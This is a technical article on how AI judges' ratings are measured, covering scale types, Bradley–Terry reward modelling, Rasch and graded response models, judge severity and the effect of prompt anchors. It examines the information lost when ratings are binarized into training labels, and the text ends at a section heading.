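# Psychometrics of AI-Generated Ratings and the Information Lost by Binarizing Them

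## From a judge's rating to a training label

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the grading of other language models. A developer gives one model a user's question and another model's answer and asks for a grade, or gives it two answers and asks which is better. A language model used this way is a *judge*, and the number or category it gives to a single response is a *rating*. Developers use judges to compare models and to produce data for training new ones.

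Before training, developers usually *binarize* the ratings, which means reducing them to two values. They might record only that a response rated 5 beat one rated 2, or count every rating of 4 or higher as a pass. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice when annotators give graded scores is to keep only which response scored higher.

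How much information is lost when a rating becomes a binary label depends on what the rating meant. The meaning of ratings is an old problem in psychometrics, the study of how to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as ability or the quality of an essay. AI judges fit into the older theory fairly easily. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) treats the response as the examinee, the rubric (the written grading criteria) as the test, and the judge as the scorer. A rating should then reflect the unobserved *latent quality* of a response, just as an exam score should reflect a student's ability.

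### How a judge rates or compares

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In single-answer grading, the judge writes a short explanation and then rates the response from 1 to 10. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but doesn't describe what a 4 or a 7 looks like. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and decides whether A is better, B is better, or they tie. Either form can include a reference solution, which helped a good deal in mathematics. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary comparison prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

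In a hybrid prompt from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the judge receives both responses at once but scores each separately, using whole numbers from 1 to 9.

A language model generates a rating as it does any other text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Where the rating belongs, it might assign 55 percent to "4" and 40 percent to "5". The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, so the same judge can give the same response a 4 today and a 5 tomorrow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions the common practice of setting the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to 0 so that the software always picks the most likely token. This makes the rating more consistent but no more correct, and it hides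 how close the probability of a 5 was to that of a 4.

Comparing every pair of responses takes more judgments than rating each response once. Four responses need four ratings but six comparisons, and forty need 780 comparisons. But Zheng and colleagues warned that single ratings may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to change more than comparisons do when the judge model is replaced. They also found that comparisons can depend on the order of the answers. When they reversed the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and Claude-v1 in 24 percent. These 2023 judges have long since been replaced, but the remedy is still useful. It is to run the comparison in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. A tie in such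 data can therefore mean either that two responses are equally good or that the verdict depended on which one came first.

A pairwise comparison also cannot show that both responses are bad, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Partly for this reason, pairwise comparisons and single-response ratings have come to be used for different purposes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise judging as central to collecting preferences, and rating one response at a time as more important where the absolute level matters, such as when grading a student's solution against a rubric.

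Most ratings use a *Likert-type scale*, a short run of ordered categories such as 1 to 5, often labelled with words ("very disfluent", "disfluent" and so on). It is named after the American social psychologist Rensis Likert, who reserved the word "scale" for the combined answers to a set of questions, so careful writers say "Likert-type" when there is only one question. The choice of range is mostly convention. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) lists 0–1, 0–5 and 0–10 as the conventional ranges for judges, then tests ten others, including 0–1000 and 0.74–1.48. Even the conventional ranges need some care, because 0–5 contains six whole numbers, not five.

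Annotators can use the same format to grade a comparison. In the data discussed in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a person marks one response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better" than another. This grade is a *preference strength*, and it records the annotator's direct judgment of the gap between the responses. A *margin* is the difference between two ratings that a judge gave to the responses separately. It is calculated afterwards, and subtracting one rating from the other needs a justification.

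### Which arithmetic the numbers allow

Suppose two judges, X and Y, each rate four responses, A, B, C and D, to the same prompt on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Response | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

Both judges rank A first, B and C tied for second, and D last, but they use the numbers differently. Real judges do this too. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that on the same 5-point scale, one model may use all five values while another effectively uses three.

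Whether X and Y disagree depends on the kind of scale they are using. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard classification, which distinguishes scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they record.

On a *nominal* scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. Anyone may swap them around, and the only sensible operations are counting the members of each class and finding the most common class. On an *ordinal* scale the order carries meaning and nothing else does. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Any relabelling that keeps the order is harmless, so one may rank the items, find the median and compute percentiles. An *interval* scale adds the requirement that equal differences stand for equal amounts. Temperature in Celsius is the usual case: one may multiply the readings by a positive constant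 and add another constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit, but one may not stretch part of the scale and leave the rest alone. Subtraction and averaging become meaningful only here. (Stevens had a fourth level, the *ratio* scale, with a true zero, for things like length. It is what one would need in order to call one response twice as good as another.)

Replacing 5 with 3 and 4 with 2, and leaving 1 as it is, turns X's ratings into Y's. The order stays the same, so if the ratings are ordinal, the two judges have reported the same thing. The median falls on B and C for both judges, but the mean moves relative to B. The mean of X's four ratings is 3.5, which is below X's rating of B, while the mean of Y's is 2, which equals Y's rating of B.

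This can change a ranking. Suppose one chatbot wrote A and D and another wrote B and C. Their average ratings are 3 and 4 from X, but 2 and 2 from Y. The second chatbot wins by X's ratings and ties by Y's, although the two judges agree on the order of every pair of responses.

Comparing differences has the same problem. For X, the drop from B to D is three times the drop from A to B, while for Y the two drops are equal. Two interval scales for the same quality, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, can differ in the size of their gaps but not in the ratios between those gaps. So, random error aside, X and Y cannot both be measuring the same quality on an interval scale. The table does not show which of them is, if either.

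The same caution applies to the scores in current model evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, and that taking a mean assumes it does. Researchers have long argued over how much this matters in practice. Stevens thought means of ordinal data were strictly improper, but he granted them "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they so often lead to useful results. He added that they go wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. Some statisticians go further and defend the usual methods as robust even when applied to ordinal data.

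There is evidence against them from research on human ratings of machine-written text. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated experiments comparing two text generators and analysed each one twice, once with a model that treats ratings as interval data and once with a model that uses only their order. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a real difference, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the interval model with 100. The simulation generated its ratings from an ordinal model, which somewhat favours the ordinal analysis, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* argues that treating ordinal scores as interval data, a routine practice on leaderboards, can systematically reverse the estimated effects, and that collecting more data does not fix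 this. Averaging will probably do no harm when two chatbots are far apart, but it can mislead in close contests between a steady model and an erratic one, like the B-and-C chatbot and the A-and-D chatbot.

### Two ways to make a binary label

An analyst can binarize the ratings in the table by choosing a *cut score*, the lowest rating that counts as a pass. With a cut score of 4, judge X passes A, B and C and fails D, while judge Y fails all four. Y's labels are now identical, so the order in Y's ratings is lost. X's labels still separate D from the rest but no longer separate A from B. A cut score of 2 for Y would have reproduced X's labels exactly, so the disagreement comes from Y's tendency to rate low, which psychometricians call severity, and from a cut score that was not adjusted for it.

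The other way to get binary labels is to compare responses in pairs. Four responses make six pairs, and B and C tie, which leaves five pairs with a winner: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over D, and C over D. Both judges produce the same five labels, so comparison has the advantage of removing the difference between them. It also removes the margins. A beats D by 4 points for X and by 2 for Y, and beats B by 1 point for both, but the binary labels record only that A won each time. Comparison removes the absolute level of the ratings as well. Four poor responses rated 2, 1, 1 and 1 would yield three pairs with a winner, and nobody could tell from those labels that the winner was a poor response.

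### From the label to a reward

Developers typically use comparison labels to train a *reward model*, which scores the responses another model writes during its own training. An algorithm then adjusts the other model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is usually an existing language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, the reward.

No comparison label contains a reward, so developers need a rule connecting the two. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which people also use to rank sports teams. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ to $i$'s share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the reward, gives

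$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward, commonly written as $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B 0.5. The difference is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins about 73% of comparisons. If the rewards were equal, it would predict that A and B are equally likely to win. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5, since only the difference matters.

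Training then adjusts the reward model so that the observed labels become probable. For each pair the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

When A is labeled the winner over B and the reward model already scores A 1 point higher, the loss is about 0.31. If the model scores A 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31 and the correction is larger. In both cases the correction raises A's reward relative to B's.

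The judge's ratings do not appear in this formula. If the current gap in reward is the same, "A beat D" (a margin of 4 for X) contributes as much as "A beat B" (a margin of 1). If the margins were used directly as differences in reward, X's 4 points would mean a 98 percent chance that A beats D, and Y's 2 points would mean 88 percent, even though the two judges may hold the same opinion. Differences in reward are measured in log-odds of winning, but a rating point has no such unit until someone establishes one. Afsharrad and colleagues observe that Bradley–Terry was built for binary comparisons and has no systematic way to include richer information.

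A cut score gives each response its own label of 1 or 0, and a model learns to predict that label without needing pairs of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models of this type for problems with right and wrong answers. Such a model trained on Y's labels at a cut score of 4 would learn that A and D are equally bad.

Either way, the path from a response to a change in a model's weights runs as follows:

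latent quality → rating → comparison or cut → training loss

A developer can inspect everything on this path except the latent quality, so explaining how that quality leads to a rating of 4 requires a statistical model of the judge.

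## How quality, strictness and category boundaries produce a rating

Item response theory is the branch of psychometrics that links recorded answers to a quality that can't be observed directly. Applied to a judge, it assigns each response a single number, θ (theta), for its latent quality, and expresses the probability of each rating in terms of θ and a few properties of the judge. Two such models recur in research on AI judges. Their formulas look similar, but their users disagree about what to do when the data don't fit the model.

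### The graded response model

The psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published the graded response model in 1969, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* derives it for AI judges. Suppose a judge forms an impression of a response, equal to θ plus random noise. Category boundaries divide the range of possible impressions into bands, one per rating. An impression between $b_4$ and $b_5$ earns a 4, and anything above $b_5$ earns a 5. So the judge gives at least $k$ whenever the impression lands above $b_k$. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which has nearly the same bell shape as the normal one, then

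$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}.$$

$a$ is the judge's *discrimination*. A high value means little noise, so ratings follow quality closely. When θ equals $b_k$, the chance of a rating of at least $k$ is one half, whatever the value of $a$.

If a response has θ = 1 and a judge has $b_4$ = 0.5, $b_5$ = 1.5 and a discrimination of 2, the chance of a rating of at least 4 is 73 percent and the chance of a 5 is 27 percent, so the chance of exactly 4 is 46 percent. With a discrimination of 4, the chance of exactly 4 rises to 76 percent. Describing the judge as forming an impression and sorting it into a band is a way to interpret the parameters, and it doesn't require believing that a language model really does this.

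Tutz (2019) points out in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* that using a cut score to merge the ratings into two groups leaves an ordinary two-category model with one boundary. With a cut score of 4, only $b_4$ still affects the result.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The other model goes back to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who worked on tests with right and wrong answers. In the late 1980s John Linacre extended Rasch's approach to tests that need human raters. The "facets" are the things that affect a rating: the response, the judge and the *item*, which here means one question the judge answers about the response, such as how fluent it is. The model is

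$$\log \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - d_i - s_j - \tau_k.$$

The left side is the log-odds that response $n$ gets a rating of $k$ rather than $k-1$. Quality $\theta_n$ raises it, while item difficulty $d_i$, judge severity $s_j$ and the step threshold $\tau_k$ lower it. All four are on the same scale, measured in *logits*.

Suppose judges X and Y from the earlier table have severities of −0.5 and 1, response A has a quality of 1, the item has a difficulty of 0, and the four step thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For X, the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3, so a 2 is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as a 1. A 3 is $e^2$ times as likely as a 2, a 4 is $e$ times as likely as a 3, and a 5 is as likely as a 4. If a 1 has a weight of 1, multiplying by these ratios in turn gives the weights of the other ratings, and dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities.

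| Rating | X: log-odds over the rating below | X: weight | X: probability | Y: log-odds over the rating below | Y: weight | Y: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.1% | – | 1 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 20.1 | 2.1% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 24.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 148.4 | 15.2% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 40.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 403.4 | 41.3% | −0.5 | 4.5 | 24.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 403.4 | 41.3% | −1.5 | 1 | 5.4% |

The average rating is 4.2 from X and 3.0 from Y. With a cut score of 4, the same response passes 83 percent of the time with X and 30 percent with Y.

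The gap between the judges' ratings narrows at the bottom of the scale because neither judge can go below 1. If a response has a quality of −3, X gives it a 1 with 70 percent probability and Y with 92 percent. In the earlier table, A likewise got 5 and 3 but D got 1 from both judges. A constant difference in severity can therefore produce unequal differences in ratings.

In a Rasch model, a threshold only compares two neighbouring ratings, and the judge doesn't pass through the lower ones to reach a 4. Calling a threshold a "step" can suggest otherwise, a misreading that Tutz traces to early papers on this family of models. One of them used the problem √(9.0/0.3 − 5), which a student solves by dividing, then subtracting, then taking the root. A student who fails at the division never reaches the subtraction, so a sequential process like this needs a different formula.

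### What the data can and cannot determine

The probabilities in the Rasch formula, like those in the Bradley–Terry model, depend only on differences, so the analyst has to choose the zero point. *DRIVE-T* (2025), a method for building tests of how well people read charts, uses thresholds that sum to zero, as the example above does. Analysts often set the average severity to zero as well. In the graded response model, the unit of the scale is also arbitrary, because doubling all the qualities and boundaries while halving the discrimination doesn't change the probabilities. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* fixes both the zero point and the unit by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

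If X and Y rate entirely different responses, these conventions can't establish whether Y's ratings are low because Y is strict or because the responses are weak. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, with 11,143 human annotators and 50,070 social media comments. Each person rated 26 comments. Six came from a shared reference set, and the other 20 overlapped with other people's batches, which linked all the annotators in one network. With AI judges, the easy solution is to have every judge rate every response.

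The judges also need a common scale. If an analyst fits a separate model to each judge and sets average quality to zero each time, a judge who rates everything a point higher than another judge will get lower category boundaries but much the same quality estimates. Comparing the quality estimates therefore won't reveal the leniency.

Ratings that a judge never gives cause a different problem. If a judge uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, the ratings provide evidence about only two of the four boundaries. The data don't show how bad a response would have to be to get a 2. An unconstrained estimate of that boundary tends towards minus infinity, and an estimate with a prior (an assumption about likely values) mostly reflects the prior. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* therefore compares judges by their estimates of quality rather than by their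 boundaries. The Rasch formula above avoids the problem by sharing thresholds among judges, but this assumes that they all space their categories alike. An analyst can also merge neighbouring categories, which Quan and Wang (2025) call category collapse. This makes it possible to estimate the model, but it still doesn't show how the judge would rate a worse response.

### Should the model fit the data, or the data the model?

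The Rasch formula has no discrimination parameter, so every judge's ratings must follow quality equally closely. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* rejects a Rasch-type model for this reason. It treats four versions of a prompt (the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms) as test items, each with its own discrimination. Kennedy and colleagues rejected the graded response model because it does allow discrimination to vary.

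If two judges have the same boundary for a pass but different discriminations, the noisier judge passes more of the responses below the boundary and fewer of those above it. Which judge is stricter then depends on the response, so a single number can't describe severity. Users of Rasch models want comparisons between responses that don't depend on which judges or items were involved, and they regard equal discrimination as a condition for that. When data don't fit the model, they suspect the judge, the item or the definition of the quality, and revise those. Kennedy and colleagues, for example, refitted their model four times, progressively removing low-quality annotators and merging response options.

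A flexible model can describe a badly behaved judge quite well, so the judge's faults may go unnoticed. But removing annotators until a strict model fits makes the final fit weaker evidence that the model was right. With AI judges, it seems sensible to fit both models and see whether the ranking of responses changes.

Rasch models also change what disagreement means. Kennedy and colleagues note that annotators with very different severities *should* give different ratings to the same comment. The model requires each annotator to be consistent.

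### Nine AI judges on a hate speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the questionnaire built by Kennedy and colleagues to nine AI judges. Four were closed models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five were open-weight models, which anyone can download (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5). The judges rated comments written by people. Ten questions covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanization, violence, genocide and hate speech overall. The question on hate speech overall had three answer options, and the others had five.

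Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the AI ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. The resulting scores ranked the comments nearly as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The distances between rating items matched less well. Respect, Attack/Defend and Insult had similar spacing on both scales, but Dehumanize, Violence and Genocide were much further apart on the AI scale. A comment had to be more extreme for the AI judges to endorse the gravest descriptions.

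To compare strictness, Sachdeva and Boudol then fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, using 70 reference comments with more than 200 human annotations each. All nine AI judges were less severe than the median human. Higher ratings on this questionnaire mean a comment is more hateful, so a less severe judge flags more comments. Severity ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. This difference of 1.09 logits means Llama's odds of choosing the next more hateful option were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger set of 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index, so more capable models tended to flag fewer comments.

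A single severity per judge misses how severity varies with the question and the group a comment targets. When Sachdeva and Boudol allowed each judge a separate adjustment for each question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine AI judges were more likely to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but they were generally more reluctant on Dehumanize, Violence and Genocide. For example, one comment told an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language. About 65 percent of the human annotators called it dehumanizing, compared with 22 percent of the AI judges. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the AI judges read the severe questions literally and apply the general label broadly. All nine judges also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the statistical model predicted.

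The order of the questions also mattered. Sachdeva and Boudol ran a second prompt that began with Genocide and moved Sentiment towards the end. Most judges became stricter, meaning less likely to choose a more hateful option, and the change was significant for the four least capable judges by the same index: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The odds of moving up an option fell by a factor of 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B and 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5. The second prompt also dropped an example from the question on dehumanization, so order wasn't quite the only difference. Even so, a shift this large would move many comments across a cut score.

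### When step thresholds come out in the wrong order

The step thresholds should rise along the scale, with "strongly agree" harder to reach than "agree". Sachdeva and Boudol found that they did for the AI judges on Sentiment, Respect, Humiliate and Attack/Defend. Insult and Status each had one step out of order. On Dehumanize, Violence and Genocide, the thresholds had no overall order.

A smaller example is a scale with three options, "disagree", "neither" and "agree", and thresholds of −1 and 1. *Item-Focussed Trees for the Detection of Differential Item Functioning* (2016) illustrates that a threshold marks the point where the probability curves of two neighbouring options cross. "Neither" is therefore the most likely answer when θ is between −1 and 1, and it has a probability of 58 percent when θ is 0. If the thresholds are swapped, "neither" is never the most likely answer for any comment,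 because θ would have to be both above 1 and below −1. When θ is 0, its probability is then 16 percent, and the two outer options have 42 percent each.

Judges can agree closely even when the thresholds are disordered, as happens if they all pick the same end of the scale and skip the middle. The AI judges' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.758 on Violence and 0.723 on Dehumanize, but only 0.547 on Genocide. The alphas come from the 70 reference comments and the thresholds from the 5,990, so the two results don't describe the same ratings. They still support the conclusion of Sachdeva and Boudol that agreement doesn't establish that a rating scale works.

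Psychometricians dispute whether disordered thresholds are a fault. David Andrich argued in 2013 that they are an anomaly, using the example of essays graded Fail, Pass or Distinction. Suppose one examiner decides only whether each essay reaches Pass, and another independently decides whether it reaches Distinction. Distinction is meant to be the harder standard, so if the estimates make it the easier one, something is wrong with the categories.

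Tutz replies that the two examiners are an extra assumption. The Rasch model requires only that, as quality rises, the higher of any two neighbouring ratings becomes more likely relative to the lower. This holds whatever order the thresholds are in. Andrich agreed that nothing in the model forces the thresholds into order, and he thought this was why a reversal could expose a problem in the data.

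Tutz seems right about the mathematics, but an analyst still has to decide what to do with a middle option that is never the most likely answer. The reason may be harmless. Two comments can be equally hateful overall while one calls for violence and the other doesn't, so few comments may fit "neither agree nor disagree". Or the judges may be using the options inconsistently. The thresholds can't distinguish these cases, but the analyst can check whether the comments that receive each option are, on average, more hateful than those that receive the option below.

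The choice of model also affects whether the problem is visible. The boundaries in the graded response model are ordered by definition, so fitting it to the same ratings would produce no warning.

Kennedy and colleagues had found disorder in the human ratings and merged response options to reduce noise. Sachdeva and Boudol report that the Genocide question became binary because its thresholds did not work for human annotators. In the final human scale, Status, Dehumanize, Violence, Genocide and Hate Speech had two options each, Humiliate had three, and Insult and Attack/Defend had four. The analysts first checked whether the finer distinctions were working, which justifies binarizing better than convenience does. They also kept more options on other questions, so the combined score could still separate mild comments from extreme ones. But the mergers that suit human ratings may not suit AI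 ratings. The AI ratings on Humiliate had well-ordered thresholds with all five options, which the human scheme would reduce to three.

### Responses that are hard to judge

A fitted model also predicts an average rating for each pair of judge and response, which an analyst can compare with the actual rating. If the model predicts about 4.2 for judge X on response A and X gives it a 2, the residual is about 2.2 points. X's severity can't explain this gap because the prediction already accounts for severity.

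In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) averaged the sizes of these residuals across a panel of judges and called the result *residual hardness*. They used 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open-weight AI judges (at most 14 billion parameters) from the Qwen3.5, Phi, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Ministral 3 and OpenChat families rated the same summaries.

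The AI and human panels agreed moderately on which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but barely on which were hard to judge, with a correlation of 0.09 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion. When Cong and colleagues kept only the human experts and the seven largest AI judges, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09.

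Some of this gap is probably noise, because an average of three or eight residuals is imprecise, and imprecision pulls any correlation towards zero. The differences between criteria are harder to explain by noise. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its panel. On consistency, which requires checking a summary against the article, 75 percent of cases were hard for the AI judges and 51 percent for the humans. On coherence the pattern reversed, with 35 percent hard for the AI judges and 57 percent for the humans.

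Cong and colleagues suggest sending cases that are easy for people but hard for AI judges to human reviewers. These cases are hard to identify in advance. The researchers trained a classifier on the wording, length and other surface features of the articles and summaries, and it ranked such a case above another case about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

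## What fixes the meaning of each number on the scale

A category boundary shows where a judge switches from 3s to 4s, but not why it switches there. The 1-to-10 prompt from Zheng and colleagues leaves the choice of boundaries to the judge. Other prompts contain anchors, which are labels, descriptions, examples or reference items that give the numbers meaning.

Suppose a judge rates the factual accuracy of answers from 1 to 5. The prompt might label only the endpoints (1 for "false" and 5 for "fully accurate"), describe all five levels, show a few rated answers, or supply the correct answer for comparison. Whoever writes the prompt also chooses the numeric range, the order of the levels, and their names (the top rating could be a 5 or an A). These seemingly cosmetic choices also affect the ratings.

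Researchers who study human raters have used anchors for decades. In *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963), Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed what became known as behaviourally anchored scales. They replaced vague labels on a form for rating nurses with examples of what nurses do. Head nurses wrote the examples, a second group of head nurses matched each one to a quality on the form, and Smith and Kendall kept the ones the second group matched consistently.

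Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, let researchers correct ratings afterwards for differences in how people use the scale. Survey respondents rate themselves and also several short descriptions of fictional people. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. For example, respondents in China rated their own say in government higher than respondents in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers used the vignettes to correct the ratings. Behavioural examples, like most anchors in judge prompts, are instead meant to change the rating itself.

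### Level descriptions and reference answers

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the effect of omitting anchors. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rated responses from BiGGen Bench, a collection of tasks with handwritten criteria and human ratings. The table gives the correlation between the human ratings and the average of the judge's five ratings.

| Anchors in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
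|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

GPT-4o rated each response five times, and those ratings were almost as consistent with neither anchor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.896) as with both (0.908). A judge's ratings can therefore remain consistent with each other while agreeing less with human ratings.

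Describing only levels 1 and 5 produced the highest correlation, although describing all five levels came close. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that the intermediate descriptions may not be worth including. That seems reasonable for ranking responses, but correlation doesn't detect a shift that affects all responses alike. If a description of level 4 made a judge stricter about giving 4s, the correlation could stay the same while far fewer responses passed a cut score of 4.

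Descriptions can cause that kind of shift. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found it in a pass-or-fail task. Ten judges (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, gpt-oss 120b, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.3) each read 600 difficult questions with the verified answers and decided whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly. Accuracy was 96.6 percent with a minimal prompt and 96.0 percent with a long one full of principles and worked examples, but the share of errors in which the judge passed a wrong answer fell from 81 to 52 percent. The judges were stricter because the long prompt included a rule that one critical error makes the whole response false. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because for 553 of the questions the "right" verdict was the one that at least 90 percent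 of the judge set-ups had given. Reducing the judges' reasoning made almost no difference.

A description of "fully truthful" is of little help to a judge that lacks the correct answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight judges (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) rate one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 1,500 questions from three benchmarks. With a description of every level from 1 to 5 but no reference answer, the judges gave the correct answers 3.91 on average and the incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the prompt also supplied the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30.

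The larger gap probably overstates the benefit. The judges rated the benchmark's own correct answer, which matched the reference, so a judge could give it a 5 just by comparing the two texts. Real responses are worded differently. The result without a reference is less open to this objection. Only 73.3 percent of the correct answers received a 4 or 5, so a cut score of 4 would have failed more than a quarter of them.

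Guerra and colleagues fixed the scale of their statistical model using ratings made with a reference, but the judges rated all the experimental answers without a reference. The scale was therefore set using an easier task than the one it measures. The model still passed its technical checks, but the researchers warn that such checks don't establish that a scale is meaningful.

### Scored examples, score names and the order of the levels

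In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe a judge that rated a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point response to its prompt, its ratings of unrelated responses shifted. This led them to test how small changes to a prompt with a 1-to-5 scale affected five judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B). The original prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The table shows how many of 2,780 ratings changed for two of the judges, again on responses from BiGGen Bench.

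| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A instead of 1 to 5 | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 added | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Most of these changes were small. When the levels ran from 5 to 1, the GPT-4o ratings that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average. Reversing the levels didn't make the judge worse either. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.567 with the original prompt and 0.584 with the reversed one. Li and colleagues compared each version only with the original, so any edit to the prompt might have caused some of the changes. Still, reversing the levels could turn many passes into fails.

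Of the changes tested, the reference answer altered the most GPT-4o ratings and was the most useful. Across the judges, a reference with a score of 5 gave accuracy at or near the best of any version. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also wrote and checked reference answers meant to deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4. When Li and colleagues attached one of these to the prompt, the judges tended to give the response the same score as the reference, especially DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models.

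One explanation is that a top-scoring answer shows what a response needs, while a single 3-point answer doesn't show which of its faults lowered its score. Behaviourally anchored scales give examples at several levels. This experiment used only one example at a time, so it didn't test a full set.

The names of the scores can matter much more when a high score means something bad. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies AI governance, reports a test in which judges rated how sexist an item was. The average was 1.68 on a scale of 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale of A to E, where A meant high sexism. Padolsey doesn't state how the letters became numbers. If A counted as 5, the letters raised the average by 1.49 points. If A counted as 1, reversing the scale gives an average of 2.83, still well above 1.68.

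The gap comes from one item, so its size shouldn't carry much weight. Padolsey's explanation is that models learn from star ratings and similar text that higher numbers are better, which makes them less likely to give a 5 to something bad. This would explain why letters had a milder effect in the experiments by Li and colleagues, where both 5 and A meant a good response.

### The numeric range

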